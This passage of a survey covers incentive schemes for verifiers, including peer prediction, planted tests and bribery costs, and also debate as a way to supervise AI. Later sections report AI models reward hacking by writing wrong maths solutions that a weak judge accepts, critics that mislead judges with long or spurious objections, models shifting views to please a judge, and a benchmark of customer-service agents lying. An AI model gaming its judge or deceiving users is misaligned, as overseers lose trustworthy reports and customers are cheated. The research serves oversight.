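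But that outcome is not an equilibrium, because with 30% of claims false, a check earns the verifier about 0.15*s* and costs only 0.04*s*, so the verifier would check every claim. In the game's equilibrium, the claimant is honest 11 times in 12, and the verifier checks 24 claims in 25 and never challenges blindly. Landis is right that the incentives don't produce complete honesty, but the challenger's stake prevents guessing. A stake of just over *s*/22 would be enough to prevent it.

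### Approving without looking

Lazy verifiers are more likely to approve claims than to challenge them. *CountChain* (Nassirzadeh, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this in a system that counts events such as views of an online advertisement. Every computer in the network receives data about each view. One claims that a view took place and gives the others a hash of the viewer's identifier. Randomly chosen verifiers search their own records for an identifier that produces the same hash, and they must supply it to vote "true". Those who vote "false" lose their stake if the majority votes "true".

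A verifier can't vote "true" blindly, and voting "false" blindly is risky. But the rule also punishes an honest verifier whose records are incomplete. When the majority votes "false", the verifiers neither gain nor lose anything, so if all the others vote "false" without looking, a verifier has no reason to search its records.

### Paying for reports that nobody can prove

Sometimes a verifier can't prove what it observed. A customer, for example, may be unable to show that a product worked badly. *Peer prediction*, a method from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), pays each verifier according to how its report relates to another verifier's.

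In the paper's example, half of all products are good and half are poor. A good product satisfies 85% of its users and a poor one satisfies 45%, so the average is 65%. Everyone knows these figures, but only each user knows whether they were satisfied.

Simply rewarding agreement would not work. A dissatisfied user should conclude that the product is probably poor, but there is still a 54% chance that the next user was satisfied. Reporting "good" is therefore more likely to produce a match. Miller and colleagues instead reward the prediction that a report implies:

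1. The verifier reports a good or a bad experience.
2. The judge calculates how likely another user is to have had a good experience, given this report. The answer is 71% after "good" and 54% after "bad".
3. The judge looks at what another verifier reported, and pays the first one according to the logarithm of the probability it had calculated for that report.

If the judge multiplies the logarithm by £10 and adds £12.43, so that no payment is negative, the payments are:

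| Verifier's report | Other verifier reports "good" | Other verifier reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | £9.03 | £0 |
| "bad" | £6.19 | £4.76 |

Suppose the other verifier is honest. A dissatisfied user can then expect £5.53 for reporting "bad" (0.536 × £6.19 + 0.464 × £4.76) and £4.84 for reporting "good" (0.536 × £9.03). A satisfied user can expect £6.42 for honesty and £5.78 for lying. Honesty pays more in both cases because a false report makes the judge's prediction worse, and the verifier's pay depends on that prediction.

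Verifiers also need a reason to try the product. A verifier who tries it and reports honestly earns £6.11 on average, while one who says "good" without trying it earns £5.87. The difference is 24p, so if trying the product takes effort worth 50p, the judge has to slightly more than double all the payments. Miller and colleagues prove that for any fixed amount of effort, some multiple is large enough.

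If verifiers report in turn and the judge compares each report with the next one, the last verifier has nobody to be compared with and no reason to be honest. The second-to-last verifier then has no honest report to predict, so it has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest comparing the last few reports with one another and keeping them secret until all of them are in.

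### When everyone gives the same answer

Honesty is an equilibrium under these payments, but so is ignoring the product. If all the verifiers always say "good", each earns £9.03, compared with an average of £6.11 for being honest. If they all always say "bad", each earns only £4.76, but a verifier who switched to "good" alone would earn nothing.

Any scheme that pays verifiers only by comparing their reports has an equilibrium in which nobody checks the claim. If no other verifier checks, the other reports contain no information about the truth, so checking can't help a verifier predict them. Verifiers then only have to choose what to report, and some combination of those choices is always an equilibrium. The judge can try to set payments so that verifiers earn more by being honest than they would in the other equilibria. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues,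 2025) mentions a scheme in which no equilibrium pays verifiers more than the honest one.

Most peer-prediction schemes also need the judge to know how verifiers' observations are related (the 85% and 45% in the example). In Han and colleagues' scheme, the judge instead learns this over many rounds. It starts with payments high enough to keep verifiers honest under a wide range of possible figures, then lowers them as its estimates improve. The scheme assumes that verifiers care only about their pay in the current round. A verifier who looked further ahead might misreport now to influence what the judge learns.

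### Mistaken and malicious verifiers

Peer prediction pays verifiers even when every claim is true, but this alone doesn't solve the verifier's dilemma. If nobody lies, a verifier can predict without checking anything that the others will report "passed". Logarithmic payments are also unreliable when lies are very rare, because a small error in estimating a tiny probability can change its logarithm a lot.

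*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) therefore combines peer prediction with planted flags, like those in Zhao's work on checking AI training. Each verifier reports whether it found a correct calculation, a particular flag or a false result. The judge compares the report with every other verifier's, looks up a score for each pair in a fixed table, and pays the verifier the average. The judge needs to know how common the flags are, but not where they are.

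The scores in the table must ensure that, if the other verifiers are honest, a verifier that checks and reports what it finds gains at least a margin *δ* after paying for the check. A verifier that reports without checking, or misreports what it found, must lose at least *δ*. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a table exists even if verifiers sometimes overlook flags or false results, as long as the judge knows how often this happens and verifiers never mistake a correct result for a false one. The scores allow for the chance that a verifier finds a flag that others have missed.

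Averaging limits the damage that malicious verifiers can do. If no reward or penalty in the table is larger than *N*, and there are *n* verifiers, a malicious one can change another's expected score by at most 2*N*/(*n* − 1). Honesty therefore remains the best choice for the others as long as the number of malicious verifiers is no more than

*δ*(*n* − 1)/(2*N*).

With 101 verifiers, a margin of £1 and a largest payment of £10, the scheme can tolerate five.

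The same limit applies to groups that coordinate their reports to earn more in total, as long as each member relies only on its own observations. If members share what they saw, they may gain by all reporting the same thing, even when their observations differed. Zhao and colleagues leave that problem open. Their guarantees also assume that most verifiers start out honest, so they don't rule out an equilibrium in which nobody checks.

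### Verifiers with something else to gain

Peer prediction assumes that verifiers care only about what the judge pays them. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) rejects it for this reason. In the paper's market, people bet on questions such as which AI model is better at a task, and submit evidence that can decide the answer. A trader who also verified evidence would want to approve only items that supported their bet. A verifier who planned to trade later would want to approve nothing, because each accepted item reduces the money left to earn.

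In the example with the two products, a dissatisfied user gains 69p by being honest, so a side payment of £1 for saying "good" is enough to make them lie. The judge could outbid it by raising all the payments by about half. But if a "good" report earned the user £1,000 elsewhere, the judge's largest payment would have to rise from £9.03 to about £13,100. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Freeman and co-authors that keeping verifiers honest despite outside interests generally requires higher payments.

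Hossain and colleagues instead have an AI model judge the evidence and let traders stake money to dispute its decisions. A trader can still be biased, but wins a dispute only by convincing the judge. Where hard evidence exists, verifiers with openly opposed interests can even be useful. Peer prediction lacks this safeguard because it uses only the verifiers' reports.

### Why judges destroy part of a stake

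A claimant and a verifier can also work together. Suppose a courier gains £4 from a false delivery report, and the fine is £36. If the platform gave the whole fine to whoever exposed the lie, the courier could have a friend expose it and hand the £36 back. A claimant on a rollup could do the same by challenging itself under another name.

If the platform destroys half of the £36 fine, the courier loses £18 even with a friend's help. The deterrence threshold is then 4/22, or 18%, instead of the 10% it would be if the courier lost the full amount. The platform would have to raise the fine to £72 to bring the threshold back to 10%. A claimant with an accomplice loses only the destroyed part, so destroying a larger share of the fine makes collusion more expensive, but it also leaves less money to reward honest verifiers for checking.

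If the platform kept the money instead of destroying it, a colluding courier would lose just as much, but the platform would have a financial reason to find lies where there are none.

### The cost of bribing every verifier

The claimant may also bribe verifiers to say nothing. Suppose *n* verifiers have found a lie that would gain the claimant *V*. Any of them could challenge it at a cost of *c* and receive a reward of *W*, so each gives up *W* − *c* by staying silent. The claimant has to pay each of them at least that much. Bribing all of them costs more than the lie gains if *n*(*W* − *c*) > *V*, which means that

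*W* > *V*/*n* + *c*.

Verifiers that challenge a claim together may have to share the reward, but if all the others have agreed to stay silent, the last one could challenge alone and collect the whole reward. A claimant who wants to bribe them all into silence therefore has to offer each verifier the full amount.

Apel, Avarikioti and colleagues (2025), in *Calyx*, use this condition to set the stake for a rollup that hides its users' payments. In the worst case, the claimant could steal everything the users have deposited, and a challenger would receive the claimant's whole stake. For deposits of $1 billion, and ignoring the cost of a challenge (at most about $65 in their tests), the claimant's stake would have to be larger than:

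| Verifiers | If the challenger receives the whole stake | If half of the stake is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 10 | $100 million | $200 million |
| 100 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $2 million |

Destroying half of the stake protects against claimants who challenge themselves, but it also halves the smallest bribe that each verifier will accept. With Mamageishvili and Felten's stake of $1 million, it would take more than 1,000 verifiers to make bribery unprofitable, but their analysis favours as few verifiers as possible. A judge that wants only a few has to require a much larger stake.

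Protection against bribery depends on how many verifiers decide independently. Somebody who runs a hundred verifiers can collect the reward only once, so the claimant needs to bribe that person only once. Apel and colleagues also point out that even if anyone may become a verifier, only a limited number can react in time, though the claimant still has to find all of them. In Apel and colleagues' example, a program pays the bribes automatically out of the stolen money, so a verifier that expects another to break the agreement does better to challenge first.

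Threatening a verifier into silence can cost less than bribing it. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study an official who can retaliate against the only person who knows about their corruption. If a judge steps in whenever that person reports something, the official can easily tell that they spoke. A judge who responds less predictably makes retaliation harder, but a weaker response to reports also deters corruption less.

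### Who checks the checkers?

A second verifier hired to watch the first would also need watching. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, shows how a judge can avoid this chain of verifiers by testing the first one.

Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without looking. Rahman proposes that Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

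Bob could still guess. If Ann takes money one night in ten, a guess of "no mismatch" is right nine times in ten. In a second example, Rahman solves this by paying more for the rarer answer. If counting takes effort worth £1, Ann can pay £1.11 for a correct "no mismatch" and £10 for a correct "mismatch". Either guess then earns £1 on average. Counting earns £2, or £1 after subtracting the effort, so Bob does equally well by counting or guessing. Slightly higher payments make counting the better choice.

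Bob earns nothing for reporting a real theft, because Ann didn't take the money. But he can't tell a theft from a test, so he will report both as long as tests are common enough. Airport security uses a similar method, showing inspectors fake images of bombs on their screens.

Rahman also gives a general condition for such contracts to work. The monitor must be able to check the workers in a way that would reveal any departure from what the judge wants them to do, even if it only checks that way occasionally. The monitor's own departures don't all have to be detectable. If a departure never changes the pattern of reports, whatever the workers do, the monitor's reports still expose the workers. If it does change the pattern, the judge can discourage it with payments like Bob's.

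The judge gets the behaviour it wants almost all the time, but not always, because the tests require a worker to misbehave on purpose now and then. As tests become rarer, the payments for passing them grow without limit. If Ann took money only one night in a thousand, the payment for a correct "mismatch" would have to be £1,000.

The tests must also look like ordinary cases. Landis warns that if only a blockchain's own operators plant errors, verifiers may check only the operators' claims. The person being monitored must also not reveal the test. In Rahman's second example, the judge secretly tells a worker either to work or to be idle, and the monitor has to find out which. If the worker tells the monitor the instruction, both can be idle and still collect their pay. Rahman notes that keeping the secret remains an equilibrium, but nothing in the contract stops them from sharing it.

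## What if the refutation is itself hard to judge?

The judges described so far recognise a refutation when shown one. But a judge may not have time to hear all the evidence, or may not understand it. A verifier can then be right and still fail to persuade the judge.

### When the judge can hear only two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a judge who understands every argument but has time for only two. In one example, a supporter of television channel A and a supporter of channel B argue over which is better. An expert has reported which channel was better on each of the five weekdays, and the judge wants to choose the channel that won at least three days. Both supporters know all five reports, but each can quote only those that favour their own channel, and neither can misquote them.

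The five reports can come out in 32 ways. If only A's supporter speaks and wins by quoting any two favourable reports, the judge chooses wrongly in the ten cases where A won exactly two days. A better rule splits the week into Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, and requires two favourable reports from the same part. A's supporter can always find such a pair if A won three or more days, but can do so in only four of the ten cases where A won exactly two. The judge therefore makes four mistakes, the fewest possible with one speaker.

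Hearing both sides helps only if they speak in turn. If each supporter has to choose one report without hearing the other's choice, even the best rule leads to an average of five mistakes. If B's supporter answers A's, the best rule leads to three. One such rule is:

| A's supporter quotes | B's supporter wins only by quoting |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
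| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose A won on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. A's supporter quotes Monday, and B's supporter cannot answer with Tuesday because A won that day too, so A wins the debate. The judge has heard only one report in A's favour but can infer a second from the missing answer.

Under this rule, Monday and Wednesday do not answer each other, although every day counts equally. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule has this odd feature. They also asked 58 students whether Wednesday or Thursday would be the better answer to Tuesday, and 69% chose Wednesday. If a debater skips Wednesday and answers with Thursday, a listener may infer that Wednesday favored the other side.

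The judge would make no mistakes if A's supporter had to name three days that A won, and B's supporter could win only by disproving one of them. When one side makes a precise claim, the other side knows which evidence to bring, as in the dispute between the cyclist and the driver. Glazer and Rubinstein leave this rule out of their comparison because they allow debaters only to present arguments.

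If one side has many more arguments than the other, the judge can detect the difference without hearing most of them. In an example from *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage tends to help or harm productivity, and asks two economists for four historical cases each. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, so both can provide four. But the politician can rank every possible set of four cases at random, publish the ranking and side with whoever presents the higher-ranked set. The first economist can choose from 35,960 sets and the second from 70, so the first has the highest-ranked set 99.8% of the time. If the politician asked for one case each, this would fall to 80%.

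### Narrowing a dispute to one step

These judges can at least check the arguments they hear. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) consider people who have to supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check themselves. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns arguing, and a person decides which one wins. In one example, the first system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the second recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Because a refutation can itself be flawed, the debate continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

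The proposal depends on the premise that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. Their judges would automatically vote against any debater they caught lying. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) later relaxed this rule in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

For some questions, a verifier can refute a lie by pointing to smaller and smaller parts of it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose the claimant says that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. The judge can add, but has time to test only one number. The claimant therefore has to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the verifier disputes one of them:

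| Range in dispute | Claimed primes | Actual primes | How the claimant splits its count | Half that the verifier disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 8, 3 above | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 12, 2 above | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 14, 1 above | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. The two counts must add up to the claimant's previous number, so if that number is false, at least one of the counts is too. If the claimant had correctly said six, the verifier would have had no false count to point to. Doubling the range adds only one round, as in blockchain disputes over long calculations.

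Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only short calculations could settle any question that a computer with limited memory could answer, however long the computer took. But real debaters, unlike perfect ones, may not always know which half is false.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debates between people, mainly on physics questions. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as saying something ambiguous and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. For debates between AI systems, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes the ambiguous statement. Its opponent could later question this copy, which would have no information about which part of the argument was in dispute.

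They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong, and neither side knows which ones. Suppose the claimant says a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows the claim is false but doesn't find the two factors. The claimant splits all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. The verifier knows this must be wrong somewhere, but if the number is large enough, no known method can efficiently find where.

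The verifier can only guess which range to dispute. If an argument has one false step and the claimant divides the disputed range into ten parts in each of six rounds, the verifier has a one in a million chance of finding the error. To deter the lie, the judge would need to set a fine of almost a million times what the claimant gains from it. Evidence against the claim exists, but nobody can find it, so the lie is nonrefutable in practice.

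Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a supporting statement that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After many such choices, some of the statements are very likely false, but the debater doesn't know which ones.

The judge can't reject all long arguments, because an honest expert may need one. A dishonest opponent could then claim that the expert's argument contains an error that nobody can locate. The judge would struggle to tell the honest argument from a dishonest one, since any step the judge checked would be right in the first and nearly always right in the second. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if there were one. This requires the argument to be short, or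 so robust that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which an honest debater never needs to do an impossibly long calculation. But the claimant has to write out its entire argument in a form that people could judge, which loses much of the saving from narrowing the debate to one step.

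### Asking the verifier for probabilities

In *prover-estimator debate*, the verifier no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead ask it how likely each part of the argument is to be true. They first published the method in 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. It works as follows, with every gain for the claimant being a loss for the verifier:

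1. The claimant answers a yes-or-no question, and the verifier says how likely "yes" is to be right. The claimant earns more if the verifier gives its answer a higher probability.
2. The claimant says whether the verifier's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. The verifier estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. If these estimates imply a different probability for the question itself, the verifier has contradicted its earlier estimate. The claimant wins the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and otherwise loses it.
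4. The claimant picks one subclaim, and the two sides repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. The stakes rise in each round.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the claimant wins or loses the difference between the verifier's estimate and the verdict.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The verifier can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the overall claim is false. If the claimant bets that one of the subclaims is true, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. The claimant could profit only if it knew more than the verifier about where the flaw was.

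An honest claimant faces the opposite danger. Suppose its argument requires 100 subclaims to be true, and all are. A dishonest verifier can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The verifier then assigns the true conclusion a probability of zero, but its estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so the claimant gains almost nothing by challenging any of them.

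Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that arguments are *stable*. If the probability of error in each subclaim is at most *ε*, the conclusion must have at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. The argument with 100 essential subclaims has a *ρ* of 100. Another argument might conclude that most studies find a drug effective because two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so *ρ* is only 4. To deny this conclusion, the verifier would have to misjudge the typical supporting study by 25 percentage points, a large error for the claimant to challenge.

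If the argument is stable and the claimant knows the answer to every subclaim, an honest claimant can expect a net gain against any verifier, however powerful. Without stability, the verifier can still prevent claimants from gaining by giving false answers, but a true claim supported only by unstable arguments will fail too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method cannot distinguish such claims from false ones. For mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, they suggest requiring debaters to supply proofs that a computer can check.

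The protection against false claims holds on average over many questions, but not for each one. The verifier needs more computing power than the claimant, and the theoretical limit on how much more grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The verifier's best strategy also depends on the claimant's.

### Random checks on robust arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes two limits of prover-estimator debate: its reliance on averages and the verifier's need to adapt its strategy to the claimant's. The claimant breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If a few errors could overturn the conclusion too easily, the verifier points this out and the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the verifier picks a subclaim at random, the claimant breaks that one down too, and so on until a person judges the last one.

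Suppose the claimant says that most of 99 published papers support a statistical method. If this is false, at most 49 really do:

| Papers the claimant counts as support | Fewest that must be false if there is no majority | Chance that a random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

The measure behind this is *fractional block sensitivity*. If it equals *ρ*, the best random check has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of hitting a false subclaim whenever the conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stability condition uses the same quantity. If the limit is 4, only the claim of 66 papers passes.

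In a debate of *d* rounds, the verifier catches a lie with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so a single debate would deter lying only if the fine were more than 63 times the gain. But the judge can repeat the debate, and because an honest claimant never loses, one loss proves that the claimant lied. Repeating the debate 300 times catches a lie about 99% of the time. By comparison, checking the whole argument would take almost a million judgements if every claim had 99 subclaims.

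On each question, honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. The verifier only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

The method requires that everyone agree in advance on how subclaims combine, and that people can tell whether a breakdown is valid. The claimant must also be able to find a robust argument and answer its subclaims correctly. Li and colleagues prove that no method can find a flaw with far fewer than *ρ*^*d* human judgements if it can learn about those judgements only by asking for them. So if the only argument for a true claim is fragile, cleverer debating rules won't help unless they use further knowledge of how people judge.

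### Are debaters better at arguing what they believe?

These results assume that the person's final verdict is correct, but real judges make mistakes. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two programs argued about an image of a handwritten digit by revealing a total of six pixels to an image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Debates in ordinary language had less consistent results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates between people failed to help judges in early experiments. Studies from 2023 and 2024 had better results when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

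In most of these experiments, "lying" meant defending an answer the researchers knew to be wrong, whether or not the debater believed it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, instead measured what four language models believed about moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 of the 300 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then argued both sides against each other, with three turns each, in front of a weaker model.

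All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view, which Carro and colleagues take as support for Irving's premise. But the judge's own views could also explain this result. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question went to the same side, regardless of which debater defended it, so it seems to have relied heavily on its own views. If it shared many of the debaters' views, they would win more often when defending those views even if sincerity made no difference.

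A second model compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. The models also tended to abandon their own view when they could choose a side and read a description of a judge who disagreed with them. So even if sincere arguments are more persuasive, that may not be enough reason for a model to make them.

When the models spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, and seems to have given too much weight to whoever spoke last. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge, by contrast, benefits from hearing the sides in turn because its rule takes the order into account.

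### Debates about questions with a right answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true and a false statement. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic, and compared debate with a single AI adviser who argued for one of the statements. Across all the experiments, 507 people took part:

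| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, after a single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Group of people with a weighted vote, after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but in most of the tests with AI judges, debate did not produce gains like those for people. Adding AI judges didn't reliably help either. When copies of the same model discussed a verdict, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The reverse happened in panels of different models.

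After a debate, individual people still chose the false statement 42% of the time. A debater that cared only about winning and could choose its side would therefore do better on average by defending the truth, which would win 58% of the time. But if it could predict which false statements people would accept, it would win more often by defending those.

### Training with debate

Training gives AI systems many chances to learn what a judge will accept. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When they trained it without an opponent, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. As a result, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

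Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play a critic as well, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
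|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the last, and accuracy then stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider the second result more important, because without correct answers to compare with, nobody would know when to stop training before accuracy fell. A weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

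The critic can cheat too, since it is rewarded as much for discrediting a correct solution as for exposing a wrong one. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer texts. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and co-authors, which also improved the solver's accuracy, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The problems were easier, and the model could solve most of them before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and co-authors limited how long the model could reason.

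One group of researchers restrained the critic by penalising critiques above a length limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words across runs. They expect that debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge without a restriction like this. But a short limit also restricts an honest critic, which may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a judge that could not have found it alone.

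## Do people and AI agents lie less when others can check?

In most of the debate experiments, the researchers decided which side each debater would defend, so these experiments can show whether checking exposes false claims, but not whether it discourages agents from making them. To test deterrence, researchers have to let claimants choose whether to lie, tell some of them beforehand that others can check their claims, and compare them with claimants whose situation is otherwise the same. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) recommends such matched comparisons and notes that much research on deception by language models relies on anecdotes or lacks control conditions.

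### When the verifier also gains from the lie

In *Web of lies*, Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera (2021) ran an online experiment with 2,177 people. In the main version, three people formed a chain. The first drew a hidden number between 1 and 30 and reported a number to the second, who reported one to the third, who sent a final number to the researchers. The instructions said that the final number should match the hidden one. But each person earned 5 cents times the final number, so all three earned more if it was too high.

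In some chains nobody could check. In others, the third person either had an 80% chance of being shown the hidden number or could click a button to see it. The researchers also ran the experiment with chains of two. The table combines their results with figures from Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera's working paper, *The limits of verification in preventing the spread of false information* (2020):

| How the last person could check | First person's average lie, chain of three | Average error in final number, chain of three | First person's average lie, chain of two | Average error in final number, chain of two |
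|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 4.8 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 80% chance of seeing the number | 5.2 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Button | 3.8 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

In chains of three, groups that could use a button to check sent a false final number 22 percentage points less often than groups that could not check. An 80% chance of seeing the number had no clear effect.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from correcting lies, not from deterring them. In chains of two, the first person lied by about the same amount whether or not anyone could check, and the final number was more accurate only because the second person sometimes corrected it. The best evidence of deterrence comes from chains of three, where the second person lied less often when the third had a button, though the first person's behaviour did not clearly change.

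The theory predicts weak deterrence here. Nobody paid a fine for an exposed lie, and the person who discovered it stood to gain from it, so the deterrence threshold was 100%. But if people cared only about money, every group would have pushed the final number up to 30, and no more than a third did. They would also have had no reason to click the button, yet 89% of those who had one clicked it. Clicking was free and did not oblige them to tell the truth, and many last players repeated the number they had received.

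Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera conclude that people are more honest when they choose to look for the truth than when somebody shows it to them, but the evidence is weak. With about 80 groups in each condition, chance could easily explain the difference between average errors of 9.5 and 7.7. More people also saw the hidden number when they had a button to reveal it (89% against 75%).

The first person told smaller lies in chains of two than in chains of three, even when nobody could check. Makovi and Muñoz-Herrera suggest this is because the first person in a chain of two cannot hide behind somebody else who might have lied. Adding a bystander who lost 5 cents for every point of overstatement made no difference. Each group played only once, so the experiment cannot show whether people would adjust to the checks over time.

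### Lies that fit the check

A judge can often check only part of a claim. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied this situation with 540 students in Nottingham, using games based on earlier work by Glazer and Rubinstein. A sender got two cards with values from 1 to 9 and reported the values to a receiver. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11, or at least 9 in another version. The sender earned 50p whenever the receiver accepted the hand. The receiver earned 50p for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

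In one condition the receiver saw neither card. In the others, the receiver saw one card, which either the receiver or the sender chose after the sender had made a claim:

| Total needed for a good hand | Who chose the card to show | Bad hands reported truthfully | Bad hands reported as exactly the total needed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | no card shown | 12% | 22% | 52% |
| 11 | receiver | 19% | 42% | 78% |
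| 11 | sender | 20% | 35% | 77% |
| 9 | no card shown | 16% | 16% | 64% |
| 9 | receiver | 19% | 42% | 87% |
| 9 | sender | 23% | 35% | 83% |

Senders with bad hands were slightly more truthful with checking, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These senders had nothing to lose by lying, like the claimants with bad proposals in Levkun's model of fact-checking.

Checking moved senders towards lies that only just reached the total they needed. Suppose a sender holds a 6 and a 2 and needs a total of at least 11. Claiming a 9 and an 8 would be safe if nobody could check, but a receiver who checked either card would discover the lie. Claiming a 6 and a 5 is safer, because the 6 is true and receivers checked the higher number about two-thirds of the time.

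Senders who could choose the card also lied more when they had a high one to show, which suggests that true evidence for one half of a claim can make lying about the other half more tempting. In the version that required 11, fewer than 8% of senders with a bad hand told the truth if they held a card of 7 or more, compared with over 24% if they didn't.

Receivers made much better decisions when they saw a card, mainly because the card itself was informative. In Glazer and Rubinstein's theory, receivers can do equally well whoever chooses the card, and in practice who chose it made no significant difference to the receivers' results. With a threshold of 11, receivers made 77% and 78% of decisions correctly, close to the 81% that was the best possible in equilibrium. These patterns persisted over 30 rounds, with only mild signs of learning.

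### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites*, tested whether warning politicians about fact-checkers makes them more accurate. In the months before the November 2012 election, they sent letters to randomly selected state legislators in nine American states. The letters explained that being caught by fact-checkers making questionable statements could damage the legislators' reputations and chances of re-election. Legislators who were sent letters were substantially less likely than the others to receive a negative rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy questioned in public.

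This finding fits the theory better than the laboratory results do, because legislators could lose votes if they were caught lying. But the experiment counted falsehoods that others noticed, which were not necessarily lies. The legislators may have checked their facts more carefully, or made fewer claims that anyone could check. The study also covered only one campaign, so it doesn't show how long the effect of one warning would last.

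### AI agents that did not know about the checks

An AI agent that makes a false statement may not know the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a set of tests that deals with this problem. A language model acts as a customer-service agent for a company that would rather not give customers what it owes them. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model what the customer is entitled to, with no customer present and nothing at stake. They count lies only when the model answers this question correctly.

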